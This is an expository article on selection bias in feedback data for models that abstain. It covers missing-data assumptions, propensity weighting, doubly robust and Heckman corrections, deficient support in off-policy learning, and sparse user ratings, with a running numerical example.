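# Selection Bias in Feedback Data When Models Are Allowed to Abstain

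## What feedback is lost when a model abstains

A machine-learning model that may abstain can decline to answer a case. An image classifier can hand a blurred scan to a radiologist, and a language model can reply "I don't know". Developers build this in because a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. But when the model abstains, nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right. Models tend to abstain on the cases they are worst at, so the feedback covers an easier set of cases than the model faces. Statisticians call this selection bias, the error of judging a whole population by a sample that was not chosen at random.

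### Definitions and a running example

Three quantities describe each case. X is the input, or the features of it that the evaluator recorded. A is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. S is the score the model would get if it had to answer, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every case has an S, but the evaluator sees it only when A = 1.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats an abstaining classifier as a base classifier that always forms a prediction and a mechanism that decides whether to reveal it. This description fits a language model a little less well, because a model that replies "I don't know" may never have formed an answer. Its hidden answer then has to be defined as the answer it would give if instructed not to abstain, and different instructions might produce different answers.

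Coverage, P(A = 1), is the share of cases that the model answers. The selective score, E(S | A = 1), is its average score on those cases, and the selective risk is its error rate on them. The counterfactual score, E(S), is the average score the model would have had if it had answered every case.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, 600 easy and 400 hard. It answers all the easy ones and 100 of the hard ones, and abstains on the other 300.

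| Questions | Number | Right | Share right | Score visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered | 600 | 570 | 95% | yes |
| Hard, answered | 100 | 60 | 60% | yes |
| Hard, withheld | 300 | 120 | 40% | no |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | in part |

Coverage is 70%. The selective score is 630 out of 700, or 90%, and the counterfactual score is 75%. The counterfactual score equals coverage times the selective score, plus the withheld share times the score on the withheld cases, or 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.75. The evaluator's log contains every number in that sum except the score on the withheld cases, 0.40.

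More data of the same kind will not supply the missing feedback. With a million questions, we could estimate the 90% very precisely but would know no more about the 40%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) states formally that, as the sample grows, the error rate measured on cases with known outcomes converges to the true error rate for such cases, which generally differs from the error rate over the whole population.

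### Three kinds of missing data

The reason some scores are hidden determines how much we can infer about them from the visible ones. Choe and colleagues take their framework from Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data. Researchers usually use three terms to classify why data are missing.

Scores are missing completely at random if abstention is unrelated to both the input and the score. The answered cases would then be a fair sample, and an evaluator could expect 90% of the 300 withheld answers, or 270, to be right. This assumption is implausible for a model that abstains for a reason, and it is false for this log, where every abstention was on a hard question.

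Scores are missing at random if, among questions with the same recorded features, abstention is unrelated to the unseen score. Despite the name, abstention can be highly systematic, as long as the recorded features account for the pattern. If the record marks each question as easy or hard, and scores were missing at random given that mark, the hard questions the model skipped would resemble the hard questions it answered. The model would have got 60% of the skipped hard questions right, or 180.

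In fact, the model would have got 120 right. It could partly predict which hard questions it would get right, and it answered those, but the label "hard" does not capture that difference between questions. These scores are missing not at random, meaning that whether a score is missing still depends on its unseen value after accounting for the recorded features.

A separate condition is overlap, also called positivity or full support. It requires the propensity P(A = 1 | X), the probability that the model answers a case with features X, to be above zero for every kind of case. In the example, the propensity is 1 for easy questions and 1/4 for hard ones, so overlap holds. If the model had abstained on all 400 hard questions, overlap would fail, and the log would contain no answered hard questions from which to learn about the unanswered ones.

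Choe and colleagues show that a richer record can make scores missing at random and still leave no overlap on some inputs. If X is the entire input and the evaluation data are independent of the training data, a classifier's scores are missing at random, because the classifier has no access to the correct label and so the label cannot influence whether it abstains. But if the classifier abstains by a fixed rule, such as whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its propensity is exactly 0 on every input below the threshold. Overlap then fails, and the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on those inputs without the recorded scores showing it. The coarse record in the running example has plenty of overlap, but its scores are missing not at random. Choe and colleagues conclude that in safety-critical uses a policy may have to require some randomness in abstention.

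### Which part of the score is missing

Scoring a model requires both its answer and the correct answer. When the model abstains, the evaluator may lack the first, the second, or both, and these three cases are easy to confuse.

On a benchmark with reference answers, the evaluator knows the correct answer when a model abstains and is missing only the model's answer. Anyone who controls the model can reveal the hidden answers and grade them. Choe and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images in 100 classes, where they had the base classifiers and could check their estimates against what the classifiers would have predicted. An outside customer may not be able to do this. Their hypothetical motivating example is an image-recognition service with a free version that abstains and a paid version that does not. The customer has labelled images and wants to know which of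 two paid versions is better, but sees only the answers that the free versions give.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a grader gives every response a reward, including abstentions, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Under a ternary reward, for instance, a right answer might earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. But all 300 withheld questions get the same 0, both the 120 that the model would have got right and the 180 that it would have got wrong, so the reward doesn't show whether the model would have been correct. This is an instance of bandit feedback, in which a learner sees the result of the action it took but not the results of the alternatives.

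When a deployed model abstains, the developer usually has no answer to grade and no reference answer to grade it against. A user asks a question, the model replies that it does not know, and the user goes elsewhere or gives up. The developer cannot later recover how the conversation would have gone if the model had answered.

When a person or another model labels the cases a model declines, the missing feedback can be on the cases it answers. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a small device that classifies easy inputs itself and sends the rest to an accurate model in the cloud. The device gets labels only for the inputs it sends on, so its feedback is skewed towards harder cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for deferring cases to people on chest X-rays in which the rarer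 class made up 3.21% of the training data. When set to defer about a tenth of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. A skewed mix of cases may also make people's labels less accurate. In an experiment with 226 participants, each classifying 150 galaxy images, people who received a heavily lopsided batch made more mistakes on the class that dominated it than people who received a balanced one.

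### A flattering average

When abstention works as intended, it removes cases on which the model does badly, and this alone raises the selective score. In the running example, the model looks 15 points better than it is.

Abstention distorts some models' scores more than others, so it also distorts comparisons between models. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, classifier A had a selective score of 0.86 and a counterfactual score of 0.86, while classifier B scored 0.81 and 0.74. The selective scores showed a gap of five points, when the real gap was twelve. A gained nothing from abstaining near its decision boundary, probably because the boundary was about right and its errors came mostly from the 15% of labels the simulation flipped at random, which were as common far from the boundary as close to it. B was less accurate on the inputs where it abstained, so leaving them out raised its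 selective score.

Abstention can also make equally good classifiers look different. In one of the CIFAR-100 comparisons, two classifiers shared the same base model, so without abstention they would have given identical predictions on every image. They differed only in the confidence they required before answering, 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. The stricter one had a selective score 0.06 higher and coverage 20 points lower.

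### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians had met the problem decades earlier. Researchers judge a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a definitive examination such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose first test looked worrying. The resulting error is called verification bias, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed what became a standard correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their example, 500 patients have an imaging test, and 100 have abnormal images. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

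Among the biopsied patients alone, the test detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and gives 35 of 60 healthy patients a normal result, a specificity of 58%. The correction assumes that biopsied patients resemble unbiopsied patients with the same imaging result. On that assumption, 50 of all the patients with normal images have cancer (5 in 40), as do about 67 of those with abnormal images (two thirds). The test therefore misses many more cancers than the biopsied patients suggested, detecting about 67 of 117, a sensitivity of 57%, but it also raises fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 91%.

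This correction assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that only the imaging result influences who has a biopsy. Even when that is true, the correction can depend on a handful of patients. If only one of the 40 biopsied patients with normal images had had cancer, instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. Abstaining models are prone to the same weakness, because the few answers they give on hard cases must represent all the ones they withhold.

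Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name in machine learning. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. A comparison of an algorithm's predictions with judges' therefore has outcomes only for the people judges thought safe to release. Judges may also respond to things in the courtroom that are not recorded in any database, in which case the outcomes are missing not at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under missing at random and overlap, but only bounds, for certain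 measures of loss, when the judge sees more than the algorithm does.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes an asymmetry from consulting for a microlender. If an officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment to observe. The same asymmetry applies to changes in a model's abstention rule. In the running example, an evaluator can use the log to calculate exactly how a stricter rule that answers only the easy questions would score (95%), but not how a looser rule that answers 200 more of the hard ones would score.

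The analogy with bail is limited because a judge selects the bail cases and the evaluator assesses a different predictor. An abstaining model selects cases by its own estimates of whether it will be right, and correctness is what the evaluator wants to measure. If those estimates are informative, the bias is larger than an unrelated filter would produce.

### Training where the feedback is

A developer who fine-tunes a model on its graded answers trains on the same sample. In the running example, hard questions are 40% of what users ask but 14% of what the developer can train on. Some methods keep only the correct answers, which lowers that share to below 10%. If the model answered every question, it would make 250 errors. Of these, 180 (72%) would be on questions it abstained from, so the training data leaves out most of the questions the model would get wrong.

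De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difference formally. If Y is the outcome and D = 1 marks the cases whose outcomes are visible, training estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), while the developer wants P(Y | X). In regions of X with no visible outcomes, the model can only extrapolate, and it may be wrong. They argue that such regions are common because the surest decisions are the ones that hide the outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, in which case records of released defendants will include none of them.

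They also tested this on reports to a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff investigate some calls and dismiss others. In a partly artificial version of the data, in which all dismissed calls were made harmless, a model trained only on investigated calls did not generalize to the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. They found no comparable loss on the real data, perhaps because staff dismissed few calls with near certainty.

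Selection can leave a model with too few examples, but it does more harm when it teaches the model a relationship that is false outside the sample. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal electrocardiogram for this invasive test only if something else alarms them, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal electrocardiogram is therefore associated with a good deal of hidden disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a warning sign even though it isn't one among untested patients.

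The models ranked tested patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Among untested patients, the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The two groups were measured on different outcomes, a stent or bypass for tested patients and a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested patients. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that do show on the trace still reached 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

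Researchers have five main responses to the missing feedback. The first, reweighting, counts an answered case more heavily the less likely the model was to answer it, so that it can represent similar cases the model withheld. If the record omits some of the reasons for abstaining, an analyst can model the selection itself or calculate bounds on the hidden score. Lenders have long used a third approach, reject inference, which assigns repayment outcomes to the applicants they turned down. A system can also explore by answering some of the cases it would normally withhold, which causes extra mistakes but provides real outcomes. Finally, a developer can give abstention its own reward and train the model to abstain when answering has a lower expected reward, without learning what the withheld answers would have been.

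## Estimating hidden performance from the answers that were given

Reweighting assumes that scores are missing at random. The best defence of this assumption is the proof by Choe and colleagues, which relies on the classifier having no access to the correct label. Among cases with exactly the same input, the hidden prediction is fixed, so the score can vary only with the label, and the decision to abstain can vary only with a random number that the classifier draws. The score and the decision are therefore independent among those cases. This holds even when the classifier abstains because its confidence is low, since it computes confidence from the input, which is the same in all of them.

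The proof requires test data that the classifier did not train on. If a public benchmark leaked into the training set, the classifier may have learned the labels, and these can influence when it abstains. The proof also treats the hidden prediction as a fixed function of the input, which suits an image classifier better than a language model that samples its reasoning word by word. A language model may get stuck on an unlucky run, which makes it more likely to abstain and more likely to be wrong if it answers. Abstention and score then share a cause outside the input, so the scores are missing not at random even if the evaluator recorded the whole question.

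### From the assumption to an estimate

Write e(X) for the propensity and m(X) for the average score on answered cases with features X, E(S | A = 1, X). Choe and colleagues show that two conditions are enough to express the counterfactual score in terms of things the evaluator can observe:

E(S) = E[E(S | X)] = E[E(S | A = 1, X)] = E[m(X)]

The first equality holds because we can average within each kind of case and then across kinds. The second relies on the missing-at-random assumption. If abstention is unrelated to the score among cases with the same features, the answered cases have the same average score as all cases with those features. Overlap guarantees that m(X) is defined for every kind of case, and Choe and colleagues require the propensity to be at least some fixed ε > 0. The selective score averages m(X) over the answered cases, while this formula averages it over all cases.

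The plug-in estimator applies the formula by fitting a model of m(X) to the answered cases, predicting a score for every case, and averaging the predictions. In the running example, the estimates of m(X) from the log are 0.95 for easy questions and 0.60 for hard ones, so the overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 81%.

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the same quantity without a model of the score. It weights each answered case by 1/e(X) and averages A × S / e(X) over all cases, with withheld cases contributing zero. Among cases with features X, a share e(X) has a visible score, and those scores average m(X), so dividing by e(X) makes the average over all of these cases m(X). The 570 right answers to easy questions count once each. The 60 right answers to hard questions have a propensity of 0.25, so they count four times each and contribute 240. The total is 810 out of 1,000,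 again 81%. The two methods agree here because the record has only one feature with two values. With many features, an analyst has to estimate m or e with a statistical model, and the two methods can give different results.

The doubly robust estimator combines them. It starts from the predicted score for every case and then uses the answered cases, suitably weighted, to correct the predictions. It is the average over all cases of

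m(X) + (A / e(X)) × (S − m(X))

If the score model is right, the corrections average zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the corrections remove the score model's error. In general, the bias is the average of (m̂ − m)(ê − e) / ê, where hats mark estimates, so it depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose an analyst estimates the score on hard questions as 0.70 when it is 0.60, and their propensity as 0.20 when it is 0.25. The plug-in estimate is then 85% and the inverse-propensity estimate 87%, but the doubly robust estimate is 80%, one point from the 81% that correct inputs would give. An analyst who ignored difficulty, using 0.90 and 0.70 for every question, would get both models wrong and return to 90%.

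The 81% estimate is still six points above the true 75%, because each answered hard question is used to represent three withheld ones that the model was less sure of. The log records that a question was hard but not how sure the model was, so better modelling of the log can't remove the error.

### How the estimators performed

Choe and colleagues compared the three estimators on simulated classifiers A and B, whose counterfactual scores were 0.86 and 0.74. In each of 1,000 runs, they used 2,000 cases to estimate the difference between the scores. Each classifier answered 20% of the time near its decision boundary and 80% elsewhere, so the simulation satisfied both conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which a nominal 95% interval missed the true difference, which should be 5%, with the average interval width in brackets.

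| Method for fitting m and e | Plug-in | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner, a blend of several methods | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

The plug-in intervals were narrow and usually missed the true value. Inverse propensity weighting worked with the super learner, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. The random forest made overconfident predictions of when a classifier would abstain. With those predictions, the inverse propensity weighting intervals missed the true value too often, while the doubly robust intervals still missed it 5% of the time.

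With linear models, the doubly robust estimator missed every time, doing worse than inverse propensity weighting. Abstaining near a boundary creates a band of low propensity with high propensity on both sides, which a linear model can't represent. The score on answered cases wasn't linear either. Both models were therefore wrong, and double robustness only protects against errors in one of them.

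The estimator allows both models to be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Analysts can therefore use flexible methods such as random forests, whose errors shrink slowly as n grows. They also need cross-fitting, which means fitting the two models on one part of the data, applying them to another part, and rotating. Under these conditions, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error in large samples.

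Choe and colleagues then compared three pairs of abstaining classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, where they could compute the true difference in each pair from the base classifiers. They used the Brier score, which rewards giving high probability to the right class. The first pair shared a base model and differed only in confidence thresholds, so the true difference was zero, and the 95% interval ran from −0.005 to 0.018. The second pair also shared a base model but abstained at random, with probabilities that depended on confidence and stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. Its interval, −0.014 to 0.008, also contained the true difference of zero. The third pair also abstained at random but had different output layers. Its measured difference was −0.029, just inside the interval of −0.051 to −0.028.

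All three intervals were right, but the method could not be expected to work for fixed thresholds, because overlap fails there. Choe and colleagues explain that the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and had similar average scores on them (0.604 and 0.576). An estimate of either classifier's score alone could not have relied on that similarity. Only the other two comparisons test the method, and both use the same dataset and random abstention that the researchers built in.

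### Training on the answered cases

A developer can use the same weights to train a new model from the log. In the standard formulation, which Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, set out, a deployed system called the logging policy sees a context x, takes action y with probability π₀(y | x), and receives reward r. For an abstaining model, the actions are the possible answers plus abstention. To estimate how much reward a new policy π would have earned, the developer averages

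r × π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

over the log. If the new policy would take a logged action twice as often as the old one did, that action's reward counts double. Training then searches for the policy with the highest estimate. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) applies the doubly robust version to logs of queries sent to different language models, in order to learn which model should handle which query. Ignoring how the logged queries had come to be assigned made the learned routing substantially worse.

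Training does not always require weights, though. If scores are missing at random, the relation between input and correct output is the same in the answered cases as in the rest, and only the mix of inputs differs, which statisticians call covariate shift. A model flexible enough to represent the true relation can learn it from any mix that covers all the inputs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a parametric model, which has a fixed number of unknowns, can represent the true relation exactly, ordinary maximum likelihood on the observed cases is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. In that case, weighting needs more data for the same accuracy.

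Weights matter when the model can't represent the true relation. If that relation is a curve and the model can only fit a straight line, training on mostly easy cases yields the best line for easy cases, which may fit hard ones badly. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that the same happens with kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit very complicated functions. Without weights it converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and with weights to the best approximation for the test inputs. The two approximations are the same if the method can represent the true function.

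It is less clear how much this matters for neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to make the well-specified case approximately realistic. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A developer who fine-tunes a large network on answered questions may therefore gain little from propensity weights. The evaluator still needs a correction, however good the model is, because the average over mostly easy questions differs from the average over all questions. And if the relation itself differs between answered and withheld cases, as it did in the electrocardiogram study, a flexible model will more accurately learn a relation that does not hold for the withheld cases.

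### When the propensity is zero

The main objection to this approach is that most abstention rules are fixed thresholds. Choe and colleagues prove that scores are missing at random given the entire input. But with a fixed threshold, the model either always answers or always abstains on a particular input, so overlap fails when we condition on the entire input.

Suppose the log in the running example also recorded the model's confidence, and the model had answered hard questions only when its confidence was above some threshold. The scores would then be missing at random, because the record would account for every abstention. But every answered question would have a propensity of 1, so weighting would change nothing. The unanswered questions would add zero to the sum, and the estimate would be 630 out of 1,000, or 63%. This is twelve points too low, whereas the estimate from the coarse record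 was six points too high.

It is hard to record enough features to explain the abstentions while still having some answers for every kind of case. Each feature that an evaluator adds makes the first condition more credible but the second less likely to hold. Both can hold only if, among cases with the same recorded features, something unrelated to correctness determines which ones the model answers. If the record contains the full input and the model answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold, it answers either all cases with the same record or none of them. With a coarser record, the model may answer only some of those cases, but which ones it answers depends mostly on its confidence, which is related to correctness.

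Sachdeva and colleagues study how zero propensities affect learning. They say that a log has deficient support when the logging policy never took some actions that a new policy might take. The bias of the inverse-propensity estimate is then minus the reward that the new policy would earn from those actions. In the running example, a policy that answers everything would earn 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from the withheld questions, which is the difference between 63% and 75%.

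Sachdeva and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, training can select a policy that is worse than the best one. The gap can equal the full range of the reward times the largest share of decisions that any candidate policy gives to unsupported actions. For example, if rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy might earn −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, and each of those earns −1, the estimate leaves out a loss of 0.6 and scores the bad policy at −0.1 too, so training could select either.

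The damage depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, because the estimator in effect gives unsupported actions a reward of zero. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every withheld answer is treated as wrong, and training gives the new model no incentive to answer anything the old one declined. If right answers instead earn 0 and wrong ones −1, withheld answers are treated as right, which rewards the new model for answering the questions the old one declined. In an experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, shifting the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale made plain inverse-propensity learning perform much worse, although the task was the same.

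### Remedies for deficient support

Sachdeva and colleagues examine three remedies. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) still lists them as the established responses.

A developer can forbid the new policy from taking any action that the old policy never took. This removes the bias, but it severely restricts an abstaining model. In a recommender system, the old policy usually tried some products for each user. An abstaining model always abstained on inputs where its confidence fell below a threshold, so its successor would have to abstain on those inputs too, even if it had become much better. This remedy performed poorly in experiments on CIFAR-10 and a credit-card dataset.

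Alternatively, the developer can fill in the missing rewards, either cautiously with the worst possible reward or more optimistically with predictions from a regression model fitted to the observed rewards. The doubly robust estimator does the latter automatically. On inputs with zero propensity, there are no answers to correct its score model, so it relies on that model alone and is no longer doubly robust. Regression generally beat the worst-case method, and the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. But when the researchers withheld input features from the regression model to make it less accurate, all the methods that relied on it got substantially worse.

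Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to limit how often the new policy may take unsupported actions. The developer can measure this from the log, because the average weight and the share of unsupported decisions add up to 1 in expectation. For a policy that answers all 1,000 questions in the running example, the average weight is 0.7, which correctly implies that 30% of its decisions have no support. This limit performed well on both datasets and did not depend on a regression model. Under it, an abstaining model would answer only a few more of the previously withheld cases with each update. That reduces the harm from a bad guess, but the developer still doesn't know how good the new answers are until the model gives them. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues conclude in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) that logged data generally can't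 remove the bias when many actions lack support, and they propose trying those actions online.

An evaluator who can't collect new data can still report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the score into a part that the data determine and a part they don't. In the running example with confidence recorded, the answered questions contribute 0.63 and the withheld ones contribute between 0 and 0.30, so the counterfactual score lies between 63% and 93%. Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome changes with the features. Suppose the model is right half the time just above its threshold, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points for each point of confidence. Accuracy on questions ten points below the threshold must lie between 30% and 70%.

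The limit is hard to choose. On a dataset with eight features scaled from 0 to 1, Khan and colleagues found that larger samples contradicted the strictest limits they tried. A limit of 5 was consistent with the data, but it is too loose to infer anything about one case from another that differs by 0.2 on a single feature. The data can also rule out a limit only where the model gave answers, and accuracy might fall faster where it stops answering.

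### Comparing cases near the threshold

One advantage of a fixed threshold is that cases just above and just below it should be nearly alike. Economists use this in the regression discontinuity design, which compares outcomes on either side of a cutoff. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to models that hand cases to a human expert. The paper calls random abstention, which Choe and colleagues assume, "impractical" for such systems. Its method needs only a ranking of cases by how strongly the system favours handing them over. The evaluator sees the model's accuracy just on one side of the cutoff and the expert's just on the other. If both would vary smoothly across the cutoff, the difference between them there is the gain from deferring at that point.

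On synthetic data, the method gave sensible results. When the model handled only 20% of cases, the expert was 36 points less accurate than the model at the cutoff, so the system was deferring too much. When the model handled 60%, the expert was 49 points more accurate at the cutoff. Overall accuracy peaked when the model handled 40% to 50%. On four real datasets, many of the estimates were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest this may be because the test sets were small and the model and the expert were about equally good near the cutoff. They also note that data can refute the smoothness assumption but never confirm it.

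When a model simply abstains, there is no expert's answer for cases below the threshold. The evaluator can still measure the model's accuracy just above the threshold and assume that it would be about the same just below. This helps estimate what would happen under a slightly looser rule, which can't otherwise be determined from the log. It doesn't show the model's accuracy on cases far below the threshold, where it is presumably worst.

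Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend the comparison to all cases by assuming that the difference in reward between two actions is the same for every input. In one of their simulations, the typical error of the estimate was about 0.06, against 0.34 for a regression method, but they had built the simulated data to satisfy that assumption. The assumption largely conflicts with the reason a model abstains selectively, which is that answering is worth more on some inputs than on others. If the difference in reward between answering and abstaining were constant, the model should answer everything or nothing.

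Their application to Mercari, an online marketplace, did not rely on that assumption. Mercari offered coupons to the 80% of target customers for whom it predicted the largest effect. In the raw data, customers selected for a coupon spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the cutoff, selection was estimated to increase spending by 35% to 92%, depending on how wide a band of customers the researchers included. The comparison thus reversed the sign of the misleading raw result, and it supported a slightly more generous policy. But it used between 2,758 and 9,602 of the 89,486 customers, and with the narrowest band the standard error was larger than the estimate.

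### Requiring some randomness

To restore overlap, Choe and colleagues propose that a regulator or auditor require the vendor of an abstaining model to supply a version that reveals its hidden answer in at least a fraction ε of the cases where it would normally abstain. All parties would agree on ε beforehand, and the vendor would not have to disclose how the model works. To justify the requirement, they cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which, by their account, Tesla's Autopilot returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A system that does this can look safer than it is, and if the vendor hides every such case, the true record is impossible to estimate. They also cite research in which some random abstention improved a classifier's performance on unfamiliar inputs or its fairness, so randomness may have benefits beyond auditing.

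An ε barely above zero satisfies the theory but may be useless in practice. In one version of their simulation, Choe and colleagues lowered the minimum chance of answering from 50% to 10%, and below 20% the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value too often. The threshold depends on how many cases there are and how hard the score is to predict. In the running example, revealing a random 10% of the 300 withheld answers would give the evaluator about 30 new scores, each representing ten withheld answers. That would be enough to estimate the counterfactual score to within about five percentage points. Revealing 2% would give about six scores and a margin of about twelve points. These answers could be shown only to an auditor, but if users have to receive them, some will get wrong answers that the model would otherwise have withheld.

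## Allowing for reasons that the record leaves out

Reweighting the running example gave an estimate of 81%, six points above the true value, because the log recorded whether a question was hard but not how confident the model was. Gaps like this are common. A deployed system may never log the model's internal confidence. A reviewer may withhold an answer because of something a customer said on the phone. Some test questions may have leaked into the model's training data without the evaluator knowing which ones. Each of these unrecorded causes affects both whether an answer appears and whether it would be right, so the scores are missing not at random.

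An analyst can try to model the unrecorded cause, which requires assumptions that the data can't test, or report the whole range of scores consistent with the data.

### Users who choose whether to rate an answer

Feedback on a deployed assistant is also missing when users choose not to give it. The assistant's developer rarely has a reference answer and often relies on users to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which very few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. These users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations contained any rating. On Meta's AI chatbot, about 0.1% of messages receive a "love" reaction, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

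People rate far more when asked to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had agreed to give feedback on each analysis they completed, and they submitted 96 ratings for 111 conversations.

The share of questions that receive a rating is the share the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that users rate. If a model answers 70% of questions and users rate 0.6% of the answers, the developer gets a rating on 0.42% of questions.

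Those four are unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or notably badly. In the user tests behind *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful or irrelevant response, but when the problem looked harmful or technical, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it. A log of ratings may therefore under-represent the worst failures.

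Nam and colleagues suggest inferring users' opinions from their next message. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. But this signal also has a selection problem. About 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, which Nam and colleagues suggest is because a user who needs a better response has to write back, while a satisfied one often doesn't. They also point out that sentiment doesn't measure correctness, since a user can be happy with a subtly wrong answer.

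Skewed ratings can also train a model not to abstain when it should. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict love reactions, treating every message without one as a negative example. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect. They studied refusals of requests, but users probably seldom give love reactions to an honest "I don't know" either.

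### Heckman's two-step correction

Economists met the same problem in studies of wages. Researchers see wages only for people who work, and people who could earn little are less likely to take a job. In the 1970s James Heckman developed a correction that models the decision to work and the wage together. Applied to an abstaining model, it has a selection equation and an outcome equation:

A = 1 if γ′W + u > 0

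S = β′X + v

W contains the recorded features that predict whether the model answers, and X contains those that predict its score. The coefficients γ and β are the weights on these features, and the errors u and v capture the unrecorded factors. Heckman assumes that u and v are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If u is mostly unlogged confidence, and the model tends to be right when it is confident, ρ is positive.

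The model answers only when u is greater than −γ′W, so the average u among answered cases is above zero. For a standard normal variable that we know to be greater than −c, the average is

λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c and Φ(c) is the probability of a value below c. This is the inverse Mills ratio. Joint normality also means that v averages ρσu for a given u. Together these give the average score on answered cases:

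E(S | X, W, A = 1) = β′X + ρσ λ(γ′W)

An ordinary regression on the answered cases leaves out the last term, and the other coefficients absorb some of its effect. Heckman's remedy is to estimate the term and include it. The analyst first fits a probit regression on all cases to predict whether the model answers, and uses it to calculate λ for each answered case. The analyst then regresses the scores of the answered cases on X and λ. With λ included, the estimate of β describes all cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If it is clearly different from zero, the unrecorded causes of answering are related to the score.

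The size of the bias depends on coverage. If a model answers 25% of cases, the cutoff is c = −0.67, the curve's height there is 0.318, and λ is 0.318 / 0.25 = 1.27. With an error correlation of 0.5, the average score on answered cases is 0.5 × 1.27 = 0.64 standard deviations too high. If the model answers 70% of cases, λ is about 0.50, and the same correlation raises the average by only 0.25 standard deviations.

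When answers are scored as right or wrong, the outcome equation instead describes a hidden quality, and an answer is right when that quality exceeds some level. In the running example, the model answered 25% of the hard questions and got 60% of those answers right. The table shows what this implies under different values of ρ.
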